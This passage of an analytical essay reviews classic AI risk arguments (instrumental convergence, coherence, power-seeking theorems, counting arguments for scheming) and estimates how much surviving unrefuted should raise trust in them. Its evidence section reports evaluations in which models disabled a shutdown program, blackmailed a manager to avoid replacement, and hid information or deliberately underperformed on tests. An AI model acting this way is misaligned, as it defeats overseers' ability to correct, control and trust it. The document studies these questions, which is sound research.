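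In that study the median delay was 849 days for misconduct and 212 days for error. *Retractions in Rheumatology* also found that misconduct took longer, at 18 months against 13 for errors in data. But *Analysis of Retractions in Nursing from Publications Between 2000 and 2024* found the opposite, with an average of 1.42 years for misconduct and 2.33 for honest errors. The main reason was that 222 of the 271 nursing papers journals retracted in 2023 had appeared only the year before. So a few decisions to retract papers in bulk can reverse the result.

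The kind of problem also matters. *The long persistence of retracted 'zombie' papers* (2026), a blog post on the published version of Joëts and Mignon's study, reports that retraction took longest for problems with data and was quickest for problems with references or peer review. This makes sense, because a reader can spot a bad reference in the text but may have to repeat the analysis to find a problem with the data.

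Publishers' policies have a large effect too. *How Ten Publishers Retract Research* (Oppenlaender, 2026) compared 46,087 retractions and found median delays ranging from 41 days at IEEE, an engineering society, to 1,568 days at PLoS, which publishes open-access science journals. These delays don't directly measure how hard errors are to find, because they also depend on why and how publishers retract papers. At ACM, a computing society, 348 of 354 retractions were for compromised peer review, nearly all from two conference proceedings that it withdrew in the same quarter of 2021.

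Even when a retraction does concern a flaw, the delay includes the time between discovering the flaw and withdrawing the paper. Retraction Watch's *Do PubPeer comments make a difference?* gives figures from PubPeer, a website where researchers discuss published papers. For 20,784 papers that received comments there before retraction, the median time from first comment to retraction was 10 months. About 60,000 papers have been retracted since the site opened in 2012, so roughly two-thirds had no comments there before retraction.

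A recent dispute over method took much longer. Retraction Watch's *Sex pay ban paper earns a retraction* (2026) describes a paper by Ciacci on how a nationwide ban on paying for sex affected reported rapes. Three critics found the results surprising because reported rapes were stable around the year of the reform. They contacted Ciacci in March 2024, and they published a reanalysis that they said "completely overturns" his conclusions. The retraction became news in June 2026, more than two years after they first contacted him. Most of that time was recognition lag, because the critics had already identified what they thought was wrong.

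Most flawed papers are never retracted. Bergman reviewed 84 mathematics papers and, by Lamport's classification, reported errors in a third of them, while Venturini and colleagues found that journals had retracted only 0.12% of all papers from 2021. The two figures cover different fields, but that alone can't explain such a large gap. The median of 640 days describes only the small minority of papers that journals retracted. Using it as the time needed to find half of all flaws would give a 15-year-old unrefuted argument about a 0.1% chance of being flawed, instead of the 20% in the earlier example.

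## Reviewing how the older AI risk arguments have fared

The best-known informal arguments for AI risk appeared between 2008 and 2023, so none is yet twenty years old. Critics have published serious objections to all of them, though most of the detailed objections appeared after 2022. As usual with philosophical arguments, no objection has persuaded everyone, but some defenders have withdrawn or weakened their original claims.

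The philosopher Joe Carlsmith set out the overall case in a 2021 report. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, lists its six premises, which concern the years up to 2070:

1. It will become possible and affordable to build powerful AI systems that pursue goals.
2. People will have strong incentives to build them.
3. It will be much harder to build aligned systems, which have the goals we intend, than misaligned ones that still look attractive to use.
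4. Some misaligned systems will seek power over people.
5. This will continue until humanity as a whole has lost power.
6. That loss will be an existential catastrophe.

The older arguments mostly concern two of these premises: that misaligned systems will be hard to avoid, and that they will seek power.

### Instrumental convergence

Bostrom gave Omohundro's 2008 argument about resources and self-protection its usual form in 2012:

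- An intelligent system could have almost any final goal. Bostrom calls this the orthogonality thesis.
- For most final goals, a system is more likely to succeed if it survives, keeps its goals, improves its own thinking and technology, and acquires resources.
- Many intelligent systems will therefore probably pursue these things.

For example, a system whose only goal is to calculate digits of π could calculate more digits with more computers, and it can't calculate any after someone switches it off. Bostrom concluded that it might try to acquire unlimited resources and eliminate anyone who could interfere.

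Most critics object to the last step. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, points out that being a billionaire would help him achieve his ends, but he is very unlikely to try to become one because he would rather have the time for other things. Some people reply that a superintelligent system would face far fewer drawbacks in acquiring wealth and technology. Gallow answers that a drawback is something an agent doesn't want, so this reply assumes something about the system's desires, which we shouldn't do if we accept the orthogonality thesis.

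Thorstad separates three claims: power would help with most goals; many intelligent agents would pursue it; and they would pursue it so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control. Only the third is strong enough for Carlsmith's conclusion, and the evidence for the first two doesn't establish it. For example, Thorstad could use more money for many purposes, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law.

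Gallow also tested the thesis mathematically. He imagined an agent about whose desires we know nothing, gave every possible outcome a random value, and assumed that the agent always chooses the act with the highest expected value. In a single choice between two acts, it is equally likely to prefer either. But Gallow found three biases in more complicated choices:

- **Towards predictable acts.** The value of an unpredictable act is an average over many random outcomes, so it tends to be middling and is less often the best of three or more. In one illustration, the agent chooses the most predictable of three acts about 38% of the time and the least predictable about 29%.
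- **Towards acts that allow more choices later.** Suppose the agent sees a different prize each day for five days and must either take it, which ends the game, or wait. If each prize is equally likely to be its favourite, it takes the first one only a fifth of the time.
- **Towards keeping its desires.** Suppose an agent that keeps its desires can choose between two outcomes, while one that changes them will certainly end up with a third. If each of the three is equally likely to be the one it now values most, it keeps its desires two-thirds of the time.

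None of these is a general bias towards survival or resources. For example, Gallow imagines an agent that can stay safe, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette and face the same choice again if it survives. The bias towards later choices makes the agent more likely to play, even though each round has a one-in-six chance of killing it. He concludes that the thesis contains "some grains of truth" but is "mostly false".

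*A timing problem for instrumental convergence* (2025) disputes even the bias towards keeping goals. It argues that an agent that gives up a goal does not act irrationally in doing so, because it no longer has the goal it fails to pursue. This may be right if rationality only requires an agent to pursue whatever goals it has at the time. But Gallow's agent ranks future outcomes by its present desires, so it has a reason to prevent a change of goals that would lead to an outcome it now dislikes.

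### A partial defence

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) defends part of the thesis using a more exact definition of power. He measures an agent's power by the results it can bring about, including gambles between them. He proves that if one path leaves open everything another does and more, an agent with random goals is more likely to choose it. If that path extends the agent's abilities in every direction, as extra money or computing power might, the agent will almost certainly choose it, and will accept a small risk of a bad outcome to do so.

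Survival usually fits this definition. A destroyed agent can't affect anything, and a surviving agent could roughly match that result by doing nothing. However, most real choices close off some possibilities while opening others. Tarsney proves that in many such cases neither option gives more power, so we can't predict what the agent will do. He expects the thesis to be more useful for predicting the behavior of agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power.

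Gallow and Tarsney reach different conclusions largely because they assume different things about what an agent can care about. Tarsney's agent cares only about final outcomes and may be able to reach the same outcome by two paths. Gallow's agent may also care about the path itself. For example, a system that calculates π might prefer not to interrupt its work to gather resources. If every difference between two paths can matter to the agent, neither path offers everything the other does, and Tarsney's main results don't apply. We would need to know what future AI systems will want before we could say which model suits them better.

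Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne write that the exact strength of these arguments is still being investigated. They compare AI systems to nation-states, which often seek power without destroying all their rivals. Others treat the question as settled. *Institutional AI* (2026), a proposal for governing AI systems, says, for example, that the thesis "establishes" that certain means are useful for a wide range of goals, but this is what the thesis claims, and it is still disputed.

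### The coherence argument

Gallow and Tarsney both assume that the agent maximises expected utility. This means that we can assign each outcome a number, its utility, so that the agent always chooses the option with the highest average utility, weighted by probability. The coherence argument is meant to show that advanced AI systems will behave this way. Omohundro gave a version in 2008, and the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky later developed it:

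- An agent that does not act like an expected utility maximiser is liable to follow a dominated strategy, one that leaves it worse off by its own standards than another it could have followed.
- Advanced AI systems will avoid such strategies.
- Advanced AI systems will therefore act like expected utility maximisers.

The usual example is someone who prefers tea to coffee, coffee to cocoa, and cocoa to tea. If they start with tea, they will pay 10p to swap it for cocoa, another 10p to swap that for coffee, and another 10p to get the tea back. They end up with the drink they started with and 30p less.

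Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, argued that no theorem supports the first premise. Writers often cite one by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, but it only states that an agent can be represented as maximising expected utility if and only if its preferences satisfy four axioms:

- **Completeness:** the agent can compare any two options, so it either prefers one or is exactly indifferent.
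- **Transitivity:** if it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C.
- **Independence:** its preference between two options stays the same if we mix both with the same chance of a third.
- **Continuity:** if it prefers A to B and B to C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.

The person with the three drinks violates transitivity, but an agent can violate completeness without losing anything. An example is an agent choosing between three holidays: a week by the sea, the same week with £50 to spend, and a week in the mountains. It prefers the sea with £50 to the sea without it, but can't rank the mountains against either. This isn't indifference, because an agent that was indifferent between the mountains and the sea without £50 would prefer the sea with £50 to the mountains.

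Two swaps that an agent like this doesn't object to can leave it with a worse holiday, so it might seem easy to exploit. Thornley's answer is a rule that the agent never chooses an option worse than one it has already turned down.

| Offer | Agent without the rule | Agent with the rule |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | Has the sea with £50 | Has the sea with £50 |
| Swap for the mountains | Accepts | Accepts |
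| Swap for the sea without £50 | Accepts, and is £50 worse off | Refuses, because it gave up the sea with £50 |

The agent with the rule ends up in the mountains, which it does not consider worse than what it started with. It still can't rank the mountains against the sea, so its preferences remain incomplete, but nobody has exploited it.

One critic pointed to the Complete Class Theorem, which does mention dominated strategies but assumes that preferences are complete and transitive, so it can't show that incomplete preferences lead to losses. In the discussion of *There are no coherence theorems*, another critic challenged Thornley to describe an intelligent and economically useful system with incomplete preferences. Thornley replied that he was working on it. Other participants suggested a system that copies human values, including our inability to rank some options, and a system that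 does nothing in unfamiliar conditions.

Finding this flaw required no new mathematics. Robert Aumann published a utility theory without the completeness axiom in 1962, decades before people in AI safety began discussing coherence arguments. Thornley says they had been discussing them for about fifteen years when he wrote. Rohin Shah had objected on different grounds in 2018 that any behaviour maximises some utility function, such as one that gives a score of 1 to exactly what the agent did and 0 to everything else. So even if the coherence argument worked, it would not show that an AI system had a dangerous goal.

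Thornley seems to be right about the theorems. Defenders can still plausibly argue that training tends to remove obviously wasteful preferences, but this is a prediction about training, and it leaves open whether the resulting preferences would be complete. Tarsney assumes expected utility maximisation, as is standard, but says he is sceptical of the coherence argument for it.

### The power-seeking theorem

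Alexander Turner and colleagues tried to formalize instrumental convergence mathematically in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2021). Their agent moves between a finite number of states and receives a reward that depends on its current state. A policy is a rule for choosing moves, and an optimal policy collects as much reward over time as possible. In his thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Turner describes power as the ability to achieve a wide variety of goals. The 2021 paper measures a state's power by the reward the agent can expect to collect from there, averaged over the different ways rewards might be assigned to states.

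Suppose an agent can shut down permanently, or continue and then stay permanently in state A or state B. We can assign rewards of 1, 2 and 3 to these three outcomes in six ways. Shutting down has the highest reward in two of them, so continuing is optimal in the other four.

The theorem generalises this. If one move leads to a region that contains a copy of everything another region offers, at least as many arrangements of the rewards favour the larger region as favour the smaller one. The theorem requires that the agent can't reach either region by any other move. Shutdown usually counts as a single state that the agent can't leave, so almost any other region is larger.

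Turner and colleagues proved this about optimal policies. They only conjectured that such agents would take resources from people. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, raised five challenges to theorems of this kind, and his 2026 paper develops three against this one. None of these challenges concerns an error in the proof.

The theorem concerns a different claim from the one Carlsmith's case needs. Even if an agent tends to avoid shutdown, we would still need to know why it would disempower everyone to do so. An agent may also want more power in this sense to benefit humanity or save whales.

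In another example, Thorstad replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large, inescapable network of harmless states in which the agent counts sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of everything the other regions offer, so the theorem favours entering it. Perhaps we could then make dangerous agents safe by telling them about Dreamland. If that seems absurd, as it does to most people, the number of states in a region is a poor guide to whether a sophisticated agent will go there.

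Thorstad's remaining objection is about where goals come from. Suppose someone can help an old lady across the street, rob her, blackmail her or murder her, and values these at 1, −100, −150 and −500. Of the 24 ways to rearrange these values, 18 make a crime the best option. But upbringing and moral learning don't assign values at random, so this doesn't mean that the person came close to being a criminal. Training doesn't assign an AI system's goals at random either, though it may still produce bad ones. This is probably Thorstad's best objection, because it applies to every argument that goes from "most possible goals are dangerous" to "the actual goals will probably be dangerous".

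### Turner's own warnings

Turner has criticised the use of his results more harshly than most outsiders. He wrote in *Clarifying Power-Seeking and Instrumental Convergence* that one connection in an early version was "a bit tautological", because both sides of the equation depended on the same variable. In the next paper, *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), Turner and Tadepalli acknowledge that trained agents need not be even approximately optimal.

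That paper replaces optimality with retargetability, which is how easily we can redirect an agent towards different outcomes by changing something like its goal. If the agent is easy to redirect and more outcomes require power than don't, then most goals will lead it to seek power. This argument covers many more kinds of agent, including some that only look for a good enough result. However, Thorstad's question about where goals come from still applies, because we can't tell which goals training will produce by counting the possible ones.

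Turner (2024) went further in *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, arguing that people had misunderstood reward. In his view, reward in modern training mainly controls how strongly each action changes the network, which doesn't imply that the network will have reward as its goal. He accused Bostrom of making this mistake in *Superintelligence* and said that it had led Turner himself to waste thousands of hours on power-seeking theorems. He also told an earlier critic that it had been a serious error not to listen to objections to studying optimal policies at all.

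Turner still thinks the theorems offer some insight into agents that plan using an internal utility function. He also admits that humans learn partly through reinforcement and often come to care about things close to reward. His reassurance does not cover systems that people deliberately train to act autonomously, which companies increasingly build.

### The counting argument for scheming

A scheming AI system would behave well in training because it wants power later and expects good behaviour to help. In a 2023 report, Carlsmith examined several arguments that training might produce such a system. One was a counting argument:

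- A system that isn't scheming needs fairly specific goals to earn high reward in training.
- A schemer can have almost any long-term goal, because it will earn high reward as a means to that goal.
- There are therefore "more" schemers than non-schemers that earn high reward.
- Other things being equal, we should expect training to produce a schemer.

Belrose and Pope (2024) objected in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* that the same reasoning leads to a false conclusion about a network that learned to add four-digit numbers. The network saw 992 of the 100 million possible problems in training. Each remaining problem could have any of 19,999 answers, so the number of functions that fit the training data has more than 430 million digits. Only a tiny share of these functions give the right answer to even half of the unseen problems. A counting argument would therefore imply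 that the network must fail on new problems, but real networks learn to add.

The example shows that even if most functions that fit the data have some property, it doesn't follow that training will probably produce a function with that property. Training strongly favours some functions over others, and counting the functions doesn't account for this.

One defender, the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger, agreed that counting functions is invalid but said his own arguments were about the network's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Many settings of the parameters can produce the same function, and training may be more likely to find functions that many settings produce. Turner answered that nobody understands these settings well enough to say whether more of them lead to scheming.

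Another reply is that overfitting, in which a network memorises examples without learning the pattern, was once a serious problem. Engineers found designs and training methods that reduce it, so today's success doesn't show that expecting failure was foolish. We may not yet have equally good methods against scheming. The arithmetic example is also an imperfect comparison. The dispute is about why a system behaves well, and a test of its arithmetic can't reveal that, because a schemer could also answer new problems correctly.

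Carlsmith welcomed the criticism and wrote that arguments about scheming had received far too little direct attention. His report already distinguished a strict version, which treats every possible goal as equally likely, from a hazier one that he took more seriously. In the hazy version, training could produce a schemer in many ways, so we should not dismiss the possibility without a good reason. Belrose and Pope's example does not refute the hazy version, but that version is much weaker because it gives us a reason to investigate scheming rather than to expect it.

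Other people still use the general form of the argument. *Counting arguments in AI safety* gives the example of a superintelligent system whose goals could lie anywhere in a vast space, where only a tiny corner is compatible with human survival. The conclusion depends on having no strong reason to expect training to select goals from that corner. Most of the disagreement is about whether we have such a reason, which counting possible goals can't settle.

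### Reviews of the whole case

Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, reviewed the classic AI risk arguments in talks and interviews between 2018 and 2020. He thought they relied too heavily on a sudden jump in AI abilities, which would leave little time to notice and correct mistakes. He also objected that they treated giving a system abilities and giving it goals as separate tasks, although machine learning usually develops both together. Some years before Belrose and Pope, he questioned the inference that the systems we build will be dangerous because most possible systems are.

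One of Katja Grace's main concerns in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (AI Impacts, 2022) is that the case may use "goal-directed" in two senses. Companies want systems that can complete tasks, which creates economic pressure to build systems that are goal-directed in some sense. But the frightening conclusions need a stronger kind of goal-directedness, such as maximising a utility function over the whole future. If the meaning changes between steps, the argument is invalid even though each step may sound true.

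Grace also compares AI systems to corporations, which can do far more than any individual, seek power, and have goals that differ from ours. Other organisations have so far been able to contain the problems corporations cause, which shows that a powerful system with imperfect goals need not be catastrophic. But corporations depend on human employees, so the comparison is less reassuring about AI systems that can think much faster than people or copy themselves. Grace concludes that AI risk is a reasonable concern, but that the argument has too many gaps to show that catastrophe is overwhelmingly likely.

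Yudkowsky and Nate Soares defended a much stronger conclusion in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, a critical review, their central claim is that current training methods will produce systems with preferences very different from ours, and that once these systems are more powerful than people, they will kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing what they want. Yudkowsky and Soares support this by comparing training to evolution, which selected our ancestors for having children but produced people who use contraception.

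The reviewers object that the book relies on metaphor, does not set out its premises clearly and offers no theory that data could refute. They are right that the comparison with evolution can't show how far an AI system's preferences will differ from those its developers intend, because evolution had no developers who could inspect its results and change the process. But researchers can test part of the book's claim by checking whether existing systems acquire unintended goals.

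Garfinkel and Grace mostly identify missing or ambiguous steps in the arguments. Yudkowsky and Soares instead try to show that the conclusion follows almost regardless of the details, so their book doesn't fill many of those gaps. It could still be right, but someone who doubted a particular step in 2022 would probably still doubt it after reading the book.

Other defenders have changed the argument to fit modern AI. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) applies it to networks that learn their goals in training rather than from written instructions. It also limits the claim about survival. A robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee has a reason to survive only until it has fetched the coffee, so the main danger comes from systems with broad, long-term goals. This narrower claim is easier to defend than the claim that nearly any goal is dangerous, but it requires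 evidence that training will produce broad, long-term goals.

### Evidence from AI systems

Researchers can now test some conclusions of these arguments directly. The conclusion with the most evidence is that training can produce unintended goals. Thorstad describes an agent that learned to collect keys as well as use them to open chests. In places with many keys, it collected them and ignored the chests. Another system was supposed to water tomatoes but was rewarded for seeing few dry ones, so it put a bucket over its head.

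Thorstad thinks such examples involve very simple systems and fall far short of a goal that would make an agent disempower humanity. He told GPT-4o to imagine it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up its research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This shows that a language model can recognise an obvious misreading of its instructions, but it is much weaker evidence about how a system would behave when it could act and had a strong incentive to do the wrong thing.

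Evidence that AI systems sometimes resist shutdown is more recent. In 2025 Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies AI risks, gave models simple tasks and warned them that their computer would shut down before they finished. OpenAI's model o3 sometimes disabled the shutdown program. Researchers at Google DeepMind found that the resistance disappeared when they told models clearly that shutdown took priority over the tasks, which suggested that unclear instructions had caused it. Palisade later reported that some models still interfered after an explicit instruction not to. Trying to finish the task may explain this behaviour better than any general wish to survive. That explanation fits the instrumental convergence argument, in which an agent avoids shutdown because it would prevent the agent from completing its task.

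In another 2025 test, Anthropic gave models control of a fictional company's email and let them discover that a manager planned to replace them. Models from several developers sometimes blackmailed the manager. Anthropic had designed the scenario to leave them few other options, so the results show that this behaviour is possible but not how common it would be in ordinary use.

There is also some evidence of scheming-like behaviour. OpenAI and Apollo Research, which evaluates AI systems for deception, reported in 2025 that several models sometimes hid relevant information or deliberately did badly on a test. Special training greatly reduced this, but the models often recognised that they were being tested, which may explain part of the improvement. These results don't make the counting argument sound, because it was about how often training should produce schemers.

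The evidence on coherence is weaker. Mazeika and colleagues reported in 2025 that larger language models answer more consistently when asked which of two outcomes they prefer. This fits the prediction that more capable systems have more coherent preferences, but answers to hypothetical questions may not match how a system acts.

A conclusion can therefore gain support while an argument for it loses support, as happened with the four-colour theorem. But the tests support much weaker conclusions than the original arguments did. They show that existing systems can resist shutdown or deceive people under some conditions, but not whether more capable systems would do so reliably or try to disempower humanity.

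### Flaws conceded, flaws disputed and arguments restated

| Argument | Conceded by a defender | Still disputed | Restated version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instrumental convergence (2008, 2012) | Options often can't be ranked by power (Tarsney) | Whether agents would pursue useful means, and how far | Power-seeking is easier to predict in agents that could gain near-total power |
| Coherence (2008) | No clear concession, though the standard theorems openly assume completeness | Whether capable systems could keep incomplete preferences | Training tends to remove wasteful preferences |
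| Power-seeking theorem (2021) | An early result was partly tautological, and trained agents need not be optimal (Turner) | Whether counting possible goals says anything about trained systems | Agents that are easy to redirect tend to seek power for most goals |
| Counting argument for scheming (2023) | Counting functions is invalid (Hubinger) | Whether any other way of counting works | Training could produce schemers in many ways, so we shouldn't dismiss the possibility |
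| The whole case | Goals need to be broad and long-term to be very dangerous (*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*) | Whether "goal-directed" keeps the same meaning throughout | Networks may learn dangerous goals in training, without anyone specifying them |

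## Judging how much trust an AI risk argument gains by surviving

Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence* in 2014, so critics have had twelve years to find a flaw in its argument that advanced AI could lead to catastrophe. If an argument like this has a 70% chance of being flawed when it appears, and nobody refutes it in twelve years, the chance falls to between 50% and 64%, depending on how quickly critics find flaws. This is a modest gain in trust, and the result depends more on the starting figure of 70% than on the twelve years. To choose that starting figure, we have to decide which other arguments this one resembles.

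### Choosing a reference class

Most proposed base rates for AI risk concern events, such as extinctions, and they vary enormously. Freitas-Groff (2023) found that different ways of combining reference classes put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2070 between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 6. Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* points out that someone could get a figure near 100% by counting the times a more intelligent human species replaced its predecessor. Users of the forum LessWrong call arguing over which reference class to use "reference class tennis".

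A base rate for arguments measures only how often a certain kind of reasoning turns out to be flawed. We still have to choose a class of arguments, but we can compare candidate classes on features that affect how easily critics find flaws.

| | Proofs | Scientific arguments | Philosophical arguments | Informal AI risk arguments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Are the terms exact? | Yes | Usually | Rarely | Rarely |
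| How many qualified people have checked each step? | Often only a few | Varies; few geologists could check Kelvin's | Many, for famous arguments | Probably few before 2022 |
| Is a counterexample possible? | Yes, if the theorem is false | Yes, by measurement | Yes, but people may dispute it | For some premises, but hardly for the conclusion |
| Do critics agree on what would refute it? | Nearly always | Usually | Rarely | Rarely |

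The terms in AI risk arguments are about as loosely defined as those in philosophical arguments. Grace suspected that "goal-directed" changes its meaning partway through the argument, and Thorstad had to separate three claims about instrumental convergence before he could criticise any of them. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu complain in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that there is no standard argument and no single text that unites the people who worry about AI. A defender can therefore answer almost any refutation by saying that it addresses someone else's version of the argument.

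It also seems that few qualified people have checked the steps. The Future of Humanity Institute's *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* reports that Garfinkel thought the arguments had received too little scrutiny, given the millions of dollars and many career changes they had motivated. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 AI experts, mostly academics. Its main table shows that 63% had at most heard of instrumental convergence, and 33% had at most heard of the AI alignment problem. Only 10% of the people Field contacted replied, and some of those came from an AI safety fellowship, so experts in general may know even less.

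Field also found that the least worried experts were the least familiar with these ideas. This may be because learning the arguments persuades people, or because people who doubt the conclusion don't bother to learn them. If doubters don't bother, the people most likely to find a flaw in the arguments aren't reading them.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a 2023 project in which eleven people worried about AI and eleven sceptics spent eight weeks reading and debating arguments about AI risk. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting events. The typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and by the end both groups could summarise each other's arguments well. But the sceptics' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 rose only from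 0.10% to 0.12%, while the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%. This makes it harder to believe that sceptics simply haven't heard the arguments, though it doesn't tell us how a typical expert would react, because the organisers had picked people who disagreed strongly.

Critics can find counterexamples to some general steps in AI risk arguments, such as Belrose and Pope's network that learned to add and Thornley's agent that can't rank its holidays. A counterexample to the conclusion is much harder to imagine, because one advanced system that turned out harmless would not refute the claim that such systems are *likely* to cause great harm.

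The two groups in the forecasting project also tried to agree on what would change their minds, looking for questions that would be answered by 2030 and would shift both sides as much as possible. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. For a typical pair of opponents, the answer would on average narrow the gap between their estimates from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. Most of the other questions mattered mainly to one side. The worried group cared most about progress in alignment research, and the sceptics about lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI systems seeking power. By contrast, number theorists needed only minutes to agree that 16 refuted Grunwald's theorem.

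Philosophical arguments are therefore the closest match, although AI risk arguments have an advantage over many of them because researchers can test some of the premises by building systems. Nobody has counted how often philosophical arguments are flawed. *Are There any Successful Philosophical Arguments?* (2017) discusses van Inwagen's standard, which requires that an argument be able to convert any ideally rational agnostic. Nearly all philosophical arguments would fail by that standard. In *Philosophical success*, Hanna (2015) finds problems with it and proposes another, under which philosophical arguments can succeed.

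An argument with true premises and valid steps may also fail to convert everyone, so the chance of a flaw should be lower than van Inwagen's standard suggests. It is probably higher than the one-third that Lamport found for mathematics papers, because those papers use exact terms. A figure of 70% lies in this range, as do 50% and 90%.

### Twelve years without a refutation

Suppose 100 arguments like Bostrom's appeared in 2014, and 70 were flawed. If critics refute half of the remaining flawed arguments every 10 years, about 30 flawed arguments will be left in 2026 alongside the 30 sound ones, so an unrefuted argument will have about a 50% chance of being flawed. If critics take 30 years to refute half, about 53 flawed arguments will be left in 2026, and the chance will be about 64%.

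The following table gives the chance of a flaw after twelve years for other inputs.

| Initial chance of a flaw | Critics find half every 5 years | Half every 10 years | Half every 30 years | Critics find none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 33% | 9% | 18% | 27% | 33% |
| 50% | 16% | 30% | 43% | 50% |
| 70% | 31% | 50% | 64% | 70% |
| 90% | 63% | 80% | 87% | 90% |

The initial chance affects the result most. If critics find half of the flaws every 10 years, raising the initial chance from 33% to 90% raises the result from 18% to 80%. If we keep the initial chance at 70% and vary how fast critics work, the result ranges only from 31% to 70%, even though the slowest critics in the table never find anything.

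Survival would count for more if critics found flaws much faster than this. If they found half of the remaining flaws every two years, the chance of a flaw would fall from 70% to about 4%. The coherence argument gives little reason to expect such speed, since Thornley's objection came 15 years after Omohundro's version. But one case can't establish a rate, and critics had raised other objections sooner.

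The age of the argument matters less. An argument from 2008 would have had six more years of scrutiny than one from 2014, which would lower the chance of a flaw from 50% to 40% at the 10-year rate. We may also be giving the older arguments too much credit for their age, because most of the detailed objections appeared after 2022 and serious scrutiny may have started only then. If we count four years of scrutiny instead of twelve, at the same 10-year rate, the chance of a flaw is 64% again.

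Some flaws may be impossible to find now because they concern systems that nobody has built. Suppose this is true of 30% of flaws, and critics find half of the remaining findable flaws every ten years. An argument that began with a 70% chance of being flawed would still have a 59% chance after surviving for twelve years. That chance would stay above 41%, however long the argument survived, until researchers could study such systems.

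### From the argument to its conclusion

These figures are about the argument, but what we want to know is whether the catastrophe will happen. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, connect the two with a formula:

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | ¬A) × P(¬A)

X is the catastrophe, A means the argument is sound, and ¬A means it is flawed. P(X | A) is the chance of the catastrophe if the argument is sound. The formula weights the chance of catastrophe in each case by how likely that case is.

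Ord and colleagues were mainly interested in reports that give a disaster an extremely low probability. Suppose a report puts the chance at one in a billion, but we think there is a one in a thousand chance that its argument is flawed and, if it is, a one in a thousand chance of disaster. The formula then gives a risk of slightly over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of that risk comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

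Doubt about an argument has the opposite effect when the argument predicts disaster with high probability. Suppose Bostrom's argument, if sound, would make catastrophe 80% likely. We also need the chance of catastrophe if the argument is flawed, which must come from other evidence. Freitas-Groff's highest and lowest figures can stand in for that chance, although they cover only extinction by 2070.

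| Chance that the argument is flawed | Chance of catastrophe, if it is 1 in 10,000 without the argument | Chance of catastrophe, if it is 1 in 6 without the argument |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40% | 48% |
| 64% | 29% | 39% |
| 90% | 8% | 23% |
| 100% | 0.01% | 17% |

These figures show how the parts of the calculation combine. They are not estimates of AI risk, because the 80% is invented and the chance of a flaw depends heavily on a guess. While the argument has a good chance of being sound, it accounts for most of the risk. Once we are sure it is flawed, only the other evidence matters, and estimates based on that evidence differ by a factor of more than a thousand.

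The last row also shows why finding a flaw in an argument for risk does not show that AI is safe. A refutation removes the support the argument gave, but the catastrophe may be likely for another reason. The claim that AI is safe needs its own argument, which may also be flawed.

Having several arguments for the same conclusion helps only if they can fail separately. Ord and colleagues give a good example from the safety analysis of the Large Hadron Collider. Some people feared that its particle collisions would create a black hole that swallowed the Earth. The analysis gave three arguments against this, each covering the case where the one before it fails. First, any such black hole would decay almost at once. Second, a dangerous one would also have to lose its electric charge quickly, which seems incompatible with not decaying. Third, even a black hole that lost its charge and didn't decay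 would either grow too slowly to matter or belong to a kind that would already have destroyed stars we can still see.

If two independent arguments each have a 50% chance of being flawed, there is a 25% chance that both are. But the arguments for AI risk are not independent. The power-seeking theorem and the counting argument, for example, both go from what is true of most possible goals to what we should expect of actual systems. If that step is wrong, both arguments fail, so the chance that both are flawed may be much closer to 50% than to 25%.

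### Testing the claim that machines have no will

Arguments that AI is safe should be judged the same way, and some are older than the arguments for risk. Arthur Samuel, a pioneer of game-playing programs, gave one in *Science* in 1960. Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel* quotes him as saying that a machine "does not possess a will" and that, apart from the occasional malfunction, nothing comes out of it that somebody has not put in. He argued that any intentions it seems to have are its programmer's, or are derived from those by the programmer's rules. People often conclude from this that a machine can't turn against us.

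If we only counted years, this would look like an excellent argument. Going unrefuted for 66 years would lower an initial 70% chance of a flaw to about 2% if critics find half of the remaining flaws every 10 years, or to 34% if they take 30 years to find half.

But the argument did not go unrefuted for 66 years, because the mathematician Norbert Wiener described the problem in the same year. In "Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation", he imagined a machine that plans a war using the rules of a war game. If the rules don't match what we want, the machine may win on points and sacrifice everything we care about, even the country's survival. This machine has no will of its own, and everything it does follows from what people put in. Samuel may well have been right about where a machine's intentions come from, but it doesn't follow that we will like the results.

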